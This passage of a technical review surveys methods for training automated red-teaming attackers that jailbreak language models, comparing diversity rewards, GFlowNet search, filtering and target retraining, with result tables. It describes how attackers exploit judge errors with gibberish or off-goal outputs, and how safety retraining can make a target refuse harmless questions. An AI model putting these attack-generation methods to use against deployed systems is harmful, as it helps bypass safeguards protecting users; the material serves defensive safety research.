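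Repeated updates probably make attacks more and more alike under both rejection sampling and policy-gradient training, though it seems unlikely that one method is always worse. A direct test would train an attacker with each method from the same starting point and compare the variety of their attacks at equal success rates.

### How diversity measures mislead

Part of the measured loss of spread comes from attacks getting longer. Longer attacks on the same goal tend to have more similar embeddings, even before training. In the first study, the untrained attackers' longest pairs of attacks were about 20 percent closer together than their shortest pairs. During training, attacks grew to 1.2–2.1 times their original length. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final spreads were 0.68–0.72 instead of 0.61–0.63.

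In the tracing study, the same adjustment for length raised the final spread from 0.55 to 0.68 with a learning target, from 0.52 to 0.57 with a frozen target, and from 0.71 to 0.84 at half the learning rate. It removed about half of the slower attacker's apparent loss of spread. The adjusted figures are rough and still include some effect of length, because late in training most pairs fell into the longest band, which has no upper limit.

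The goal itself affects embeddings much more than the strategy does. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, had a language model write prompts that combined 50 goals with various known strategies. With one encoder and one list of strategies, the average cosine distances were:

- 0.28 between prompts with the same goal and the same strategy
- 0.35 between prompts with the same goal and different strategies
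- 0.65 between prompts with different goals and the same strategy

The pattern was the same with a second encoder and a second list of strategies. Comparing attacks only within a goal, as Tava does, avoids most of the problem, but the measured distance then changes little when the strategy changes. In this test, going from different strategies to a single one reduced the distance by about a fifth, while Tava's attackers lost more than a third of their spread. He used a different encoder, so the comparison is loose, but his attackers probably became alike in more than their choice of strategy.

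Pooling attacks on different goals can make a repetitive attacker look varied. Song and colleagues tested the suffix-writing attacker ADV-LLM on the AdvBench goals. Its pooled diversity score was 0.30, close to the 0.37 of their own attacker, which they had trained for diversity. They then removed from the embeddings whatever a linear model could use to identify the goal. ADV-LLM's score dropped to 0.004, while their own attacker's stayed at 0.36. The correction can change rankings even when diversity is measured within each goal. On within-goal distance, the attacker Jailbreak-R1 scored slightly higher than the attacker TROJail before the correction, but only half as high as TROJail after it.

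*Active Attacks* reports that attackers that choose their own goals and are trained for diversity could have high cosine distances between their prompts while most of those prompts stayed within a few categories of harm. Three sample prompts from one attacker were worded differently, but all sought a person's address or whereabouts. *Active Attacks* therefore proposes a categorical distance, which is 0 for two prompts in the same category of harm and 1 otherwise. Its average is essentially the Gini–Simpson index. This measure cannot detect near-copies within a category. When the developers supply the goals, as Tava did, it mostly reflects their list of goals rather than the attacker.

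Measures of wording can miss the narrowing. Tava also measured the distance between attacks on the same goal by comparing their three-word sequences. This distance stayed within 4 percent of its starting value in every run, even as one opening took over, because few attacks share any three-word sequence to begin with and a common opening adds very little overlap. Two 60-word attacks that share only their first four words have two three-word sequences in common out of 114 distinct ones, so their distance is still 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1.

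## Changing the reward to keep attacks varied

A reward for success alone gives the thousandth copy of an attack the same score as the first, and Tava's attackers lost more than a third of their spread under such a reward. Rewarding variety as well can help, but an attacker can learn to exploit the flaws in any measure of variety, just as it can exploit a judge's mistakes.

### Novelty bonuses

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known version of this approach in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*. They pointed out that the usual reward does not favour attacks the attacker has never tried.

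They kept the harm score r and a KL penalty and added three terms, so that an attack x earns

r − β log( π(x)/p0(x) ) − λ₀ log π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x).

The term −log π(x) is an entropy bonus, larger for attacks the attacker rarely writes. B₁ is the negative of the attack's Self-BLEU score against all the attacks written so far in training, and B₂ is the negative of its cosine similarity to them. The λs are fixed weights.

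The entropy bonus doesn't account for which prompts the attacker has already sent. If an attacker switches between ten prompts with equal probability, each earns a bonus proportional to log 10, no matter how many times the attacker has sent it before. The novelty terms shrink as copies of a prompt accumulate, which pushes the attacker to look for different prompts.

Hong and colleagues trained GPT-2 attackers with 137 million parameters, using three random seeds per method. When the target continued film reviews, the curiosity-driven attacker drew about as many toxic replies as plain PPO, but with far more varied attacks. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it also drew more toxic replies than plain PPO, probably because successful attacks were harder to find, so exploration helped. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased the embedding distance between attacks but did not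 change Self-BLEU. Rewarding low Self-BLEU improved both measures. Neither a higher sampling temperature nor a different KL weight gave the same combination of success and variety.

The researchers measured variety with the same two quantities they rewarded, so some of the gain may be specific to those measures. OpenAI researchers later used this method as a baseline and found that its attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader, even though their diversity scores seemed high.

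### Success as a constraint

Zhao and colleagues changed two parts of this design in DiveR-CT. First, they compared each attack with its 16 nearest neighbours among past attacks, instead of with the whole history. Averaging over the whole history weakens the novelty signal as training goes on. Suppose an unusual attack has an average similarity of 0.10 to 100,000 earlier ones. If the attacker sends it another 1,000 times, the average rises only to 0.109, so the attacker still gets almost the same novelty reward for repeating it. With DiveR-CT's method, after 16 copies all the neighbours are identical to the attack, and its novelty is as low as it can be.

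The second change was to have the attacker maximise variety instead of the harm score, provided that its average harm score stays above a threshold. The trainer enforces the threshold by raising the weight on the harm score when the average is too low and lowering it when the average is high enough. Zhao and colleagues argue that a classifier score of 0.96 is no more useful to developers than one of 0.83, so an attacker should not give up variety for the difference.

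The constraint applies to the average score, not to each attack. An average of 0.7 could mean that every attack scores 0.7, or that 70 percent score 1 and the rest score 0. The results are much closer to the second case. With thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the share of attacks scoring above 0.5 was 49, 69 and 87 percent. In practice, the threshold sets how many attacks may fail, which is still useful because developers can discard the failures.

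Zhao and colleagues compared the methods at similar success rates by also tuning the harm weight of the curiosity method. They measured variety only among successful attacks, with higher numbers meaning more variety:

| Attacker | Attack success rate | Variety of wording (Self-BLEU) | Variety of meaning (embeddings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Curiosity | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
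| DiveR-CT | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Curiosity | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Curiosity | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Most of the improvement over plain PPO comes from having a novelty reward at all. DiveR-CT makes the wording clearly more varied at the highest success rate and adds small gains elsewhere. Its success rate is also more stable when the target model changes, whereas the curiosity method became much less successful against safety-tuned Llama models because its reward weights were fixed.

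An ablation of DiveR-CT illustrates the problem with optimising a single measure of diversity. When the method compared each new attack with the whole history of attacks instead of the 16 nearest neighbours, the average embedding distance rose from 0.39 to 0.41, but three other diversity scores fell, though not by much more than the variation between runs. Average distance can be high even when attacks form a few tight clusters that are far apart.

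Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the attacks were useful for safety training. They fine-tuned the target, a small GPT-2 model, on ordinary instructions mixed with successful attacks paired with refusals. Models trained on DiveR-CT's attacks withstood three sets of test prompts better than models trained on attacks from the curiosity method or plain PPO. The DiveR-CT and curiosity attackers in this test had nearly equal success rates, so the variety of DiveR-CT's attacks is a plausible explanation for its advantage over the curiosity method. One tactic was still common, as five of the ten sample attacks that the researchers print from their main experiment are requests for humour or satire.

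### Varied goals and repeated attempts

If an attacker chooses its own goals, a novelty bonus can reward it as much for changing the subject as for changing tactics. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI separated the two in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They used a language model to write thousands of goals, then trained the attacker to achieve the goal it was given. The list of goals provided the variety of subjects, so training only had to produce effective and varied ways of achieving each goal.

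Each goal had its own criterion. If the goal was to make the target model promote daily exercise, for example, a second language model acted as judge and was asked whether the target's answer urged daily exercise. The score was the probability the judge gave to "yes". OpenAI calls this a rule-based reward. It makes training possible for goals that no existing classifier covers. This matters for prompt injection, where an answer may be harmless and wrong only because the user never asked for it.

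To vary the tactics, the researchers had the attacker write five attacks in a row for each goal and showed it its earlier attempts and their results. From the second attack on, it got a higher reward the more the attack differed from the most similar earlier one. Before comparing the attacks' embeddings, the researchers removed the directions associated with the goals in the batch, so that mainly differences in style counted. They rewarded the first attack for resembling an example in the attacker's instructions, since the examples were varied. They also penalised length, because the attacker could easily raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text.

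The full reward was the product of these parts, so an attack with a success score near zero received almost no reward, however original it was. If the parts had been added instead, a failed attack could still have been rewarded for its novelty.

Beutel and colleagues trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, with three runs per method. For jailbreaks, the averages over ten attempts per goal were:

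| Attacker | Success by moderation classifier | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Assigned goals, one attempt in training | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Assigned goals, five attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Assigned goals, five attempts, novelty of style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

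Despite these success rates, the attackers rarely achieved their goals. In training, the researchers averaged a score from OpenAI's moderation classifier with a score from the criterion for the goal, so an attacker could earn half the maximum while ignoring its goal. Judged by the criteria alone, the attacker trained with one attempt succeeded 15 percent of the time, and those trained with five attempts only 3 percent. They had largely learned to elicit anything that the classifier would flag. Multiplying the two scores would have removed this shortcut, but successes would then have been rare at first.

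The prompt-injection test avoids this problem because the criterion was the only success score. The success rate was 2 percent for the untrained attacker, 32 percent after training with one attempt, 42 percent with five attempts, and 35 percent with five attempts and novelty of style. The attacker trained for novelty of style had the highest style diversity of the trained attackers, 0.62 compared with 0.56 for training with one attempt, but results varied too much between runs to call this a reliable gain. There is better evidence that attackers trained with five attempts learned to vary their tactics, since their attacks became more diverse over successive attempts. The attacks of those trained with one attempt did not become more diverse, even when the attackers were told to try something different.

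### Rewarding strategies and content: CoFiBreak

CoFiBreak, by Song and colleagues, uses GRPO to train an attacker that writes whole conversations, and it rewards two kinds of variety. The first reward is for using strategies that other attacks on the same goal rarely use. The second is for differing in content, such as the persona or the requested format, because an attacker could use several strategies with the same template. Training applies both rewards from the start, although the name is short for "coarse-to-fine".

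For the first reward, a language model labels each message in a conversation with any of seven broad strategies, such as role play or gradual escalation. The labels give each attack i a strategy mix pᵢ, and averaging these mixes over the group gives p̄. The reward is

−Σₖ pᵢₖ log p̄ₖ − α H(pᵢ),

where k runs over the strategies and H(pᵢ) is the entropy of the attack's own mix. Suppose 80 percent of the group's mix is role play and 20 percent is gradual escalation. An attack that uses only role play gets −log 0.8 = 0.22, and one that uses only escalation gets −log 0.2 = 1.61. The second term, with α set to 0.3, mildly favours attacks that concentrate on few strategies. The reward has to differ between attacks because GRPO subtracts the group average, so a single score for the variety of the whole group would cancel out.

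The content reward compares each attack's embedding with that of the most similar attack in its group and with those of its 16 nearest neighbours from recent training steps. The researchers first remove information about the goal from the embeddings.

Both rewards apply only to attacks that follow the required format and score above 0.45 for effectiveness. Song and colleagues otherwise largely followed SEMA, the GRPO attacker that Feng and colleagues trained for success alone. The base model, training goals, group size and effectiveness score were the same, which makes the comparison unusually clean:

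| Measure | SEMA | CoFiBreak |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, ASR@1 and ASR@10 | 77.2%, 97.1% | 82.7%, 98.8% |
| HarmBench, ASR@1 and ASR@10 | 70.6%, 98.1% | 68.6%, 98.1% |
| Diversity on AdvBench | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Diversity on HarmBench | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Transfer to Claude Opus 4.6, AdvBench ASR@10 | 24.4% | 71.0% |
| Transfer to Gemini 3.1 Pro, AdvBench ASR@10 | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| Transfer to GPT-5-mini, AdvBench ASR@10 | 26.9% | 20.0% |

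The 98.8 percent is not very informative, because SEMA was already close to 100 percent and four fifths of the AdvBench goals were in the training set. More importantly, variety roughly doubled with little or no loss of success against the training target. Transfer improved greatly on one model but not on the other two, so more variety does not guarantee better transfer.

The diversity scores resemble what CoFiBreak rewards, but Song and colleagues also counted strategies with a separate list of 397 entries that they had not used in training. Across equal numbers of successful HarmBench attacks, CoFiBreak used more distinct strategies than SEMA, the strongest baseline: 1.6 times as many on Claude Opus 4.6, 1.9 times as many on GPT-5-mini and 2.0 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Equal numbers matter because an attacker that succeeds more often would otherwise have more chances to show a new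 strategy.

To see what each part contributed, the researchers trained variants and tested them with five attacks on each of 30 goals:

| Variant | ASR@1 | Diversity within a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 66.7% | 0.26 |
| No strategy reward | 57.3% | 0.24 |
| No content reward | 60.0% | 0.18 |
| Content reward without removing the goal | 70.7% | 0.22 |
| No effectiveness threshold | 41.3% | 0.32 |

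With only 150 attacks per variant, differences in success of less than about 11 points could easily be due to chance. Without the threshold, the attacker had the highest diversity but lost more than a third of its success rate, presumably because nothing limits how varied failed attacks can be. When the researchers roughly doubled both rewards for variety, ASR@5 also fell, from 93 to 73 percent.

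*MJ* (2026), another method for attacks in conversation, offers an optional bonus with a similar threshold but a different measure. The bonus is based on how much an attack adds to the log-determinant of a matrix of similarities within the group. The determinant is larger when the attacks' embeddings point in many different directions. With embeddings of length 1, an attack unrelated to all the others gets log 2 = 0.69, while each of 16 identical attacks gets log(17/16) = 0.06. This bonus needs no list of strategies, unlike CoFiBreak's strategy reward, whose list is fixed before training and so cannot include a kind of attack that nobody has described yet.

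### When a diversity term makes training collapse

Padmakumar and colleagues used a simpler method for NVIDIA's general-purpose attacker. They collected attacks from the untrained model, then also rewarded new attacks for being dissimilar, on average, to this reference set. They gave this reward the same weight as the success reward.

With the diversity term, Qwen3-8B as both target and judge, and one pass over the data, success on the training goals fell slightly, but success on unseen goals rose and the successful attacks became more varied than even the untrained model's. With Gemma-3-12B as target and judge and three passes, training collapsed and the attacker hardly ever succeeded, although the same settings without the diversity term had produced the researchers' best attacker. Each result comes from one run, and the researchers lacked the computing power to look for the cause. The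 difference in target, judge or number of passes could have contributed.

Two weaknesses could make the design fragile. The term compares attacks with a fixed set and not with one another, so an attacker could score well by repeating one text that is unlike anything in the set. It could also earn this reward with attacks that fail, because there was no effectiveness threshold. The scale of the rewards may have made this worse. The appendix on these runs gives the reward for a success as 0.2, while the main text gives 1. If 0.2 is right, lowering the average similarity by 0.2 was worth as much as a successful attack.

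Padmakumar and colleagues may have had little need for a diversity reward, because their attacker tended to use the varied examples and disguises in its training prompts. Even without one, the best trained attackers' successful attacks were only slightly less varied than the untrained model's. Varying the instructions is simple and cannot destabilise the reward, but it mostly limits the attacker to ideas that the model writing the instructions could already produce.

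### Choosing varied data for filtering

Rejection sampling needs no diversity reward, because developers can shape the training set directly. They can limit how many attacks of each kind enter it, remove near-duplicates, or give rare successes more weight. If a selection rule works badly, they can select again from the same pool of attacks without querying the target model again.

Quotas stop the most successful strategy from taking over. Suppose an attacker uses strategies A and B equally often, and they succeed 60 and 30 percent of the time. If the attacker learns to match the filtered attacks exactly, each round of plain filtering doubles the ratio of A to B. After five rounds, A makes up 97 percent of the attacks and the overall success rate is 59 percent. If developers instead keep equal numbers of successes from each strategy, the split stays even and the success rate stays at 45 percent,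 14 points lower. Keeping the best attack on each goal is also a quota, but it balances goals rather than strategies, so the attacker could still end up using the same strategy for every goal.

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* uses a grid of harm categories and attack styles for a similar purpose. It stores training data separately for each cell, so common kinds of attack cannot crowd out rare ones. It also trains several specialised attackers and rewards them for producing the kind of attack requested. Together, these changes increased grid coverage by 28 percent over earlier methods, but that figure does not isolate the effect of the separate stores.

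*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) combines a quota with the removal of near-duplicates. The attacker writes thousands of prompts for each safety policy, which covers a whole class of harm. The target, or a smaller model standing in for it, answers each prompt five times, and the prompt's score is the number of harmful answers. The researchers keep the same number of top-scoring prompts for every policy. They then repeatedly find the two most similar prompts in the training data and delete one, so that the attacker also learns from less common attacks that work. They train with DPO, using low-scoring prompts as the negative examples. The researchers report that this fine-tuning can improve success and diversity together. That is encouraging for the quota and the removal of near-duplicates, but both might have different effects in plain fine-tuning on successes.

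*Jailbreak-R1* (2025) applies a selection rule before reinforcement learning. It starts from a public collection of jailbreak prompts, removes unsuitable ones and uses K-means clustering to pick 2,000 varied examples. A language model then writes new attacks imitating these, and the attacker trains on the new attacks by ordinary fine-tuning. This gives the attacker a broad starting repertoire, but one based on other people's prompts rather than its own successes. Because an attack's goal dominates its embedding, developers who use such a rule should apply it within each goal or remove the goal from the embeddings first.

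Weighting keeps all the successes but changes how much each one counts. Suppose a pool contains 300 successes with strategy A, 80 with B and 10 with C:

| Weight of each success | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Effective number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 77% | 21% | 3% | 390 |
| 1/√(count for its strategy) | 59% | 30% | 11% | 289 |
| 1/(count for its strategy) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 78 |

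The last column is (Σw)²/Σw², a standard estimate of how many equally weighted examples would be as informative as the weighted set. Full balancing makes each C attack count 30 times as much as an A attack, so the attacker may memorise the ten C texts. The square-root rule is a compromise that quadruples C's share and loses only about a quarter of the effective examples. The closest evidence from trained attackers comes from CoFiBreak, whose strategy reward also favours rare strategies but works through GRPO rather than weights on a filtered set.

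Weights and quotas also magnify judge errors. If the judge has a false-positive rate of 2 percent, a strategy that never works produces about ten apparent successes in 500 attempts. It would look exactly like strategy C, and full balancing would give it a third of the training weight. Re-scoring before fine-tuning therefore matters most for the rarest strategies.

A selection rule can't add strategies that are missing from the pool, so developers may also need to change how they sample. In the version of *Jailbreak-Zero* without fine-tuning, the attacker writes half of its prompts freely. For each prompt in the second half, it receives a successful attack from the first half and an instruction to choose a different topic. Developers could use the same procedure to build a more varied pool for filtering, and could instruct the attacker to change the tactic instead of the topic.

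## Exploring with reinforcement learning, then filtering and fine-tuning

Developers can fine-tune a model on filtered attacks from a different model. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues train one attacker with reinforcement learning and store every attack it finds. They then fine-tune the original model on the stored attacks that worked.

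### Sampling in proportion to reward

The first stage trains the attacker as a GFlowNet (generative flow network), a type of model that researchers also use to design molecules. A GFlowNet aims to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. An attack with half the reward of another should appear half as often instead of disappearing. The reward is

R(x) = p0(x)^(1/γ) · exp( ℓ(x)/β ).

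Here p0(x) is the probability of prompt x under the starting model, and ℓ(x) is the logarithm of the judge's harm probability, averaged over the target's answers. The researchers used five answers per prompt and set β to 0.1 and γ to 1. With γ at 1, the GFlowNet is trained towards the same kind of distribution as the KL-penalised optimum, with ℓ(x) in place of the success rate s(x).

The logarithm strongly favours attacks that work consistently. Suppose the judge scores all five answers to one attack at 0.2, while for another attack it scores one answer at 0.96 and the other four at 0.01. Both attacks average 0.2, but at β = 0.1 the first attack's harm term is about a billion times larger.

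The training loss for one attack, called trajectory balance, is

L(x) = ( log Z + log πθ(x) − log R(x) )².

- log πθ(x) is the log-probability that the current attacker writes x, summed over its tokens.
- log R(x) is the logarithm of the attack's reward.
- Z is a single number that training adjusts along with the attacker's weights. It should end up equal to the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts, which nobody can calculate directly.

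If the loss is zero for every prompt, then πθ(x) = R(x)/Z, which is the GFlowNet's target distribution. Suppose an attack has a log-reward of −30 and log Z is currently −5. The attack's log-probability should then be −25. The loss pushes the log-probability up if it is −28 but down if it is −22, even though the attack works. GRPO would keep raising it as long as the attack's reward was above its group's average.

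On freshly written attacks, however, the GFlowNet step is an ordinary policy-gradient step. The average gradient with respect to the attacker's weights is

2 E[ (log πθ(x) − log R(x)) ∇log πθ(x) ],

because the log Z term averages to zero, like any other baseline. This is twice the gradient of the KL distance between the attacker and R/Z, which KL-penalised policy gradients also reduce. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, point out a similar link between their version of the loss and RLOO.

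The GFlowNet can also learn from attacks that the current attacker did not write. The equation should hold for every prompt, so the trainer can reuse old attacks without PPO's correction for changed probabilities. About half of each batch of 128 attacks came from a replay buffer of earlier ones. The current attacker wrote the rest, some of them at a random temperature between 0.5 and 2 to widen the search.

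### Filtering what the search found

The GFlowNet's output depends heavily on β and γ. Lee and colleagues give three example prompts that all score close to the maximum for harm. The prompts' log-probabilities under the starting model are −83, −88 and −26. With γ at 1, an ideal GFlowNet would generate the third prompt more than 10²⁴ times as often as either of the others, partly because it is shorter. Putting more weight on harm would reduce this imbalance, but could make the attacker produce unnatural text that exploits the judge's mistakes.

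The second stage replaces these weights with two thresholds. The researchers kept every stored prompt with a harm score above 0.7 and a log-probability above −100, then fine-tuned the starting model on them by maximum likelihood. All three example prompts pass both thresholds and count equally in fine-tuning. This is one round of rejection sampling fine-tuning, except that the prompts come from every version of the attacker during the search.

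When the researchers varied β between 0.01 and 1, the GFlowNet alone lost either variety or success, while the fine-tuned attacker kept a good balance of both across the range.

### Results against Gemma-2b-it

The attacker, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, had no assigned goals and first learned from 3,003 harmful prompts in public datasets. The researchers then trained it against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google chat model, with Llama Guard as the judge. Finally, they tried 1,024 prompts from each attacker on Gemma-2b-it and ten other models.

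| Attacker | Success on Gemma-2b-it | Success on ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting, no training | 18.31% | 7.71–27.31% |
| Fine-tuned on public prompts | 3.94% | 0.16–6.26% |
| REINFORCE | 98.45% | 0% on nine, 90.81% on Mistral-7B |
| PPO with novelty reward | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet alone | 11.57% | 4.48–43.64% |
| GFlowNet, then filtering and fine-tuning | 85.16% | 22.94–77.16% |

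REINFORCE had the highest success rate on its own target, but it produced nearly the same prompt every time. Its transfer results therefore show little more than that one prompt worked on the target and failed on nine other models. Developers looking for shared weaknesses would learn far more from the two-stage attacker.

The GFlowNet alone did worse than few-shot prompting. Lee and colleagues suspect that successful attacks on safety-trained targets were too rare. Yet the search had stored enough good attacks for the second stage, fine-tuning, to reach an 85 percent success rate. Every prompt kept for fine-tuning had scored well across five of the target's answers, so a model that reproduced the filtered set exactly would have succeeded almost every time.

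The filter can only be as accurate as its judge. When the researchers used a hate-speech classifier as the judge against Llama-2-7b-chat, the attacker learned to request violence against invented groups. The target refused, but its refusals repeated the violent words. The classifier scored the four refusals printed in the paper between 0.72 and 0.96, while Llama Guard gave them at most 0.02. Llama Guard also makes mistakes. In one of the printed successes, it gave a score of 0.85 to mostly harmless business advice that the target wrote in answer to a muddled question about selling jackets.

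The two-stage attacks were also useful for safety training. After the researchers trained Gemma-2b-it to refuse them, new prompts from the same attacker succeeded 3.75 percent of the time. When they trained the model on REINFORCE's attacks instead, the two-stage attacker still succeeded 81 percent of the time.

### The pool depends on the explorer

To test how much the search method mattered, the researchers replaced the GFlowNet with PPO using Hong and colleagues' novelty reward. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the GFlowNet search collected 9,021 prompts that passed the filter, and the fine-tuned attacker succeeded 62.7 percent of the time. The PPO search collected none, leaving no data for fine-tuning.

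Developers should therefore judge an explorer by the attacks it collects as well as its final success rate. Lee and colleagues go further and call a diversity-seeking search crucial, but their ablation doesn't establish that because it omits the simplest explorer, an attacker that samples without reinforcement learning.

The study's figures suggest that plain rejection sampling could have worked. The GFlowNet search generated about 320,000 new prompts, since it ran 5,000 updates of 128 prompts and half of those prompts were replayed. Few-shot prompting succeeded 8.1 percent of the time on Llama-2-7b-chat, so the same number of prompts would have produced about 26,000 successes. Even the attacker fine-tuned on public prompts, which succeeded 0.17 percent of the time, would have produced about 540. Fewer would have passed the stricter filter, and many of the few-shot prompts might have been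 close copies of the examples. But some successful prompts would probably have remained for training, and a comparison with rejection sampling would show what the GFlowNet adds.

The PPO result also looks like a failed run rather than a limit of the method. PPO with the novelty reward scored 0 percent on Gemma-2b-it, below the 3.94 percent of the fine-tuned model it started from. The paper gives detailed settings for the GFlowNet but none for the PPO and REINFORCE baselines, which may have been poorly tuned.

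The same kind of attacker, trained using PPO with a novelty reward, did much better in the next study, *Active Attacks*. It succeeded about 82 percent of the time, averaged over four targets. The attacker in this study was about 12 times larger and the targets were different, so the two results are not directly comparable. Results also varied widely between training runs. On gemma-3-4b-it, the mean and standard deviation imply that two of the three runs succeeded almost every time and the third almost never.

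Other experiments support the two-stage method but don't show which stage matters most. In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 attacker against Gemma 3 and raised the attacker's success rate from 8 to 79 percent. They added both stages at once and tried no other reinforcement-learning method. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* ranks a GFlowNet above REINFORCE, but on a score that rewards variety, which REINFORCE does not optimize for.

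Transfer may be weaker on newer models. *Neural Genetic Search in Discrete Spaces* (Kim, Choi et al., 2025) used the two-stage method to train GPT-2 to attack Llama-3.2-3B. With ordinary sampling, the mean harm score was 0.59 on Llama-3.2-3B and between 0.05 and 0.50 on five other models.

### Reusing stored attacks on a new target

Stored attacks are also useful when the target changes. Lee and colleagues took every prompt from the search against Gemma-2b-it, rescored it on a new target, filtered by the new scores and repeated only the second stage. They did this for three other Gemma models and two Llama models. The adapted attackers succeeded significantly more often on these targets than the original attacker did.

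Re-scoring stored attacks against a new target requires new answers from the target but no new search, so it takes far less time than training from scratch. Developers who use any kind of filtering can do the same if they keep their failed attacks as well as their successes, since a prompt that failed on the old target may work on the new one. However, the pool is limited to what the first search found, so it may not contain prompts that exploit a weakness only the new target has.

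### When a GFlowNet narrows too

In theory, a GFlowNet keeps every kind of attack that earns a good reward. In practice, it can still end up with only a few. Kwon and colleagues trained several 1.5-billion-parameter attackers against a Qwen2.5 model of the same size. They took 1,024 prompts from each and counted the distinct groups among the successful ones:

| Attacker | Success rate | Distinct attacks |
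|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with novelty reward | 36.8% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

Stable-GFlowNet changes the original method in three ways. It drops the factor p0(x) from the reward and gives almost no reward to prompts whose seven least likely tokens are too improbable. This still blocks gibberish but no longer favours the most predictable wording. It also removes Z by comparing attacks in pairs, so that Z cancels:

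( log[πθ(x₁)/πθ(x₂)] − log[R(x₁)/R(x₂)] )².

Finally, it ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, where the difference may be noise from the target or the judge.

In Kwon and colleagues' ablations, the fluency rule had a larger effect than removing the learned Z, which they emphasise as a source of instability. Replacing p0(x) with the fluency rule while keeping the original loss raised the number of distinct attacks from 14 to 67. Removing Z then raised it to 108, and ignoring near-equal pairs raised it to 121. Removing Z by subtracting the batch average instead of comparing pairs worked about as well, with 106 distinct attacks. With no fluency check, the attackers found no successful attacks because they exploited the judge with gibberish.

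### Retraining the target between searches

*Active Attacks* keeps the original GFlowNet loss but changes the target model during training. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues divided the 5,000 attacker updates into five rounds. After each of the first four, they trained the target to refuse the attacks found so far, reset the attacker to its starting weights and emptied its replay buffer. Attacks that the target had learned to refuse no longer earned much reward, so the reset attacker had to look for others. They kept successful attacks from all rounds in a separate archive and finally fine-tuned the original attacker on it.

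Tava's attacks became similar to one another even though the target was also being trained, but he never reset his attacker, and his target updates were much smaller than those of Yun and colleagues. They trained the target for 200 steps at a time, with batches of 1,024, and reset the attacker. Either difference could explain why their attacks stayed more varied, and their main experiments apply both changes together.

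The researchers measured variety by the kind of harm each prompt was meant to elicit. Variety rose each round and levelled off after five rounds. In the printed examples for one target, this method's prompts cover six of the judge's 11 categories, while each rival method's prompts all fall into one category.

To test whether the attacks helped with safety training, the researchers trained the target to refuse 1,024 prompts from each method. They then attacked the retrained target with prompts from all six methods and measured the defence rate, the share of attacks it resisted. The second column below gives the published averages over four targets. The third averages the published results against only the other three attackers trained by reinforcement learning.

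| Source of the training attacks | Defence rate, all six attackers | Defence rate, other three trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.59% | – |
| REINFORCE | 81.48% | 63.6% |
| PPO with novelty reward | 82.86% | 66.3% |
| GFlowNet, two-stage | 91.00% | 82.9% |
| Active Attacks | 99.71% | 99.7% |

The published averages make the weaker methods look better than they are because they include each method's own attacks. They also include prompts from two simple attackers, which the original targets already resisted 98 percent of the time. Active Attacks has a larger lead when both groups are excluded. Its row in the third column leaves out its own attacks, which were the hardest for the other retrained targets, but its retrained targets resisted 99.6 percent of those too.

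The GFlowNet baseline included the filtering and fine-tuning stage, and all the reinforcement-learning methods had the same number of reward queries, so retraining the target and restarting the attacker seem to account for the gain. The researchers also used prompts found against the smallest target to retrain nine larger models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. These models resisted 97 to 99 percent of attacks, compared with 56 to 99.7 percent after training on the GFlowNet's prompts.

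Some of the gain may come from refusing harmless requests. One "attack" printed in the paper is an ordinary question about how to treat tetanus, which the judge classed as unsafe specialised advice. A target that learns to refuse such questions gets a higher defence rate but becomes less useful. The researchers found no meaningful loss on six general benchmarks, but those benchmarks do not test for unnecessary refusals.

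Retraining the target and restarting the attacker also improved the REINFORCE and PPO attackers, so the method does not depend on GFlowNets. Developers could use it with rejection sampling by training a copy of the target to refuse the attacks already found, then sampling a new pool against that copy. In MART, which also retrained its target between rounds, restarting the attacker might have kept it from refining the same attacks.

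### Why "400 times" overstates the difference

Yun and colleagues also report that their method, Active Attacks, improved the "cross-attack" success rate more than 400-fold, from 0.07 to 31.28 percent. The higher figure is the success rate of Active Attacks prompts on a target trained to resist the GFlowNet's attacks, while the lower figure is the success rate of the GFlowNet's prompts on a target trained to resist Active Attacks. The ratio therefore reflects differences in both the attackers and the targets' defences.

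The full results for that target, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, allow a comparison of the two attackers on the same model:

| Target trained to resist | Success of GFlowNet prompts | Success of Active Attacks prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.66% | 77.38% |
| REINFORCE | 11.91% | 26.53% |
| PPO with novelty reward | 20.05% | 23.21% |
| GFlowNet | 0.20% | 31.28% |
| Active Attacks | 0.07% | 0.81% |

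On the original target, the GFlowNet's prompts succeeded more often. The second and third rows are the fairest test on a retrained target, because neither attacker supplied the training data. There, the Active Attacks prompts succeeded 2.2 and 1.2 times as often as the GFlowNet's. Averaged over all four targets, the ratios in these rows are 1.5 and 1.2.

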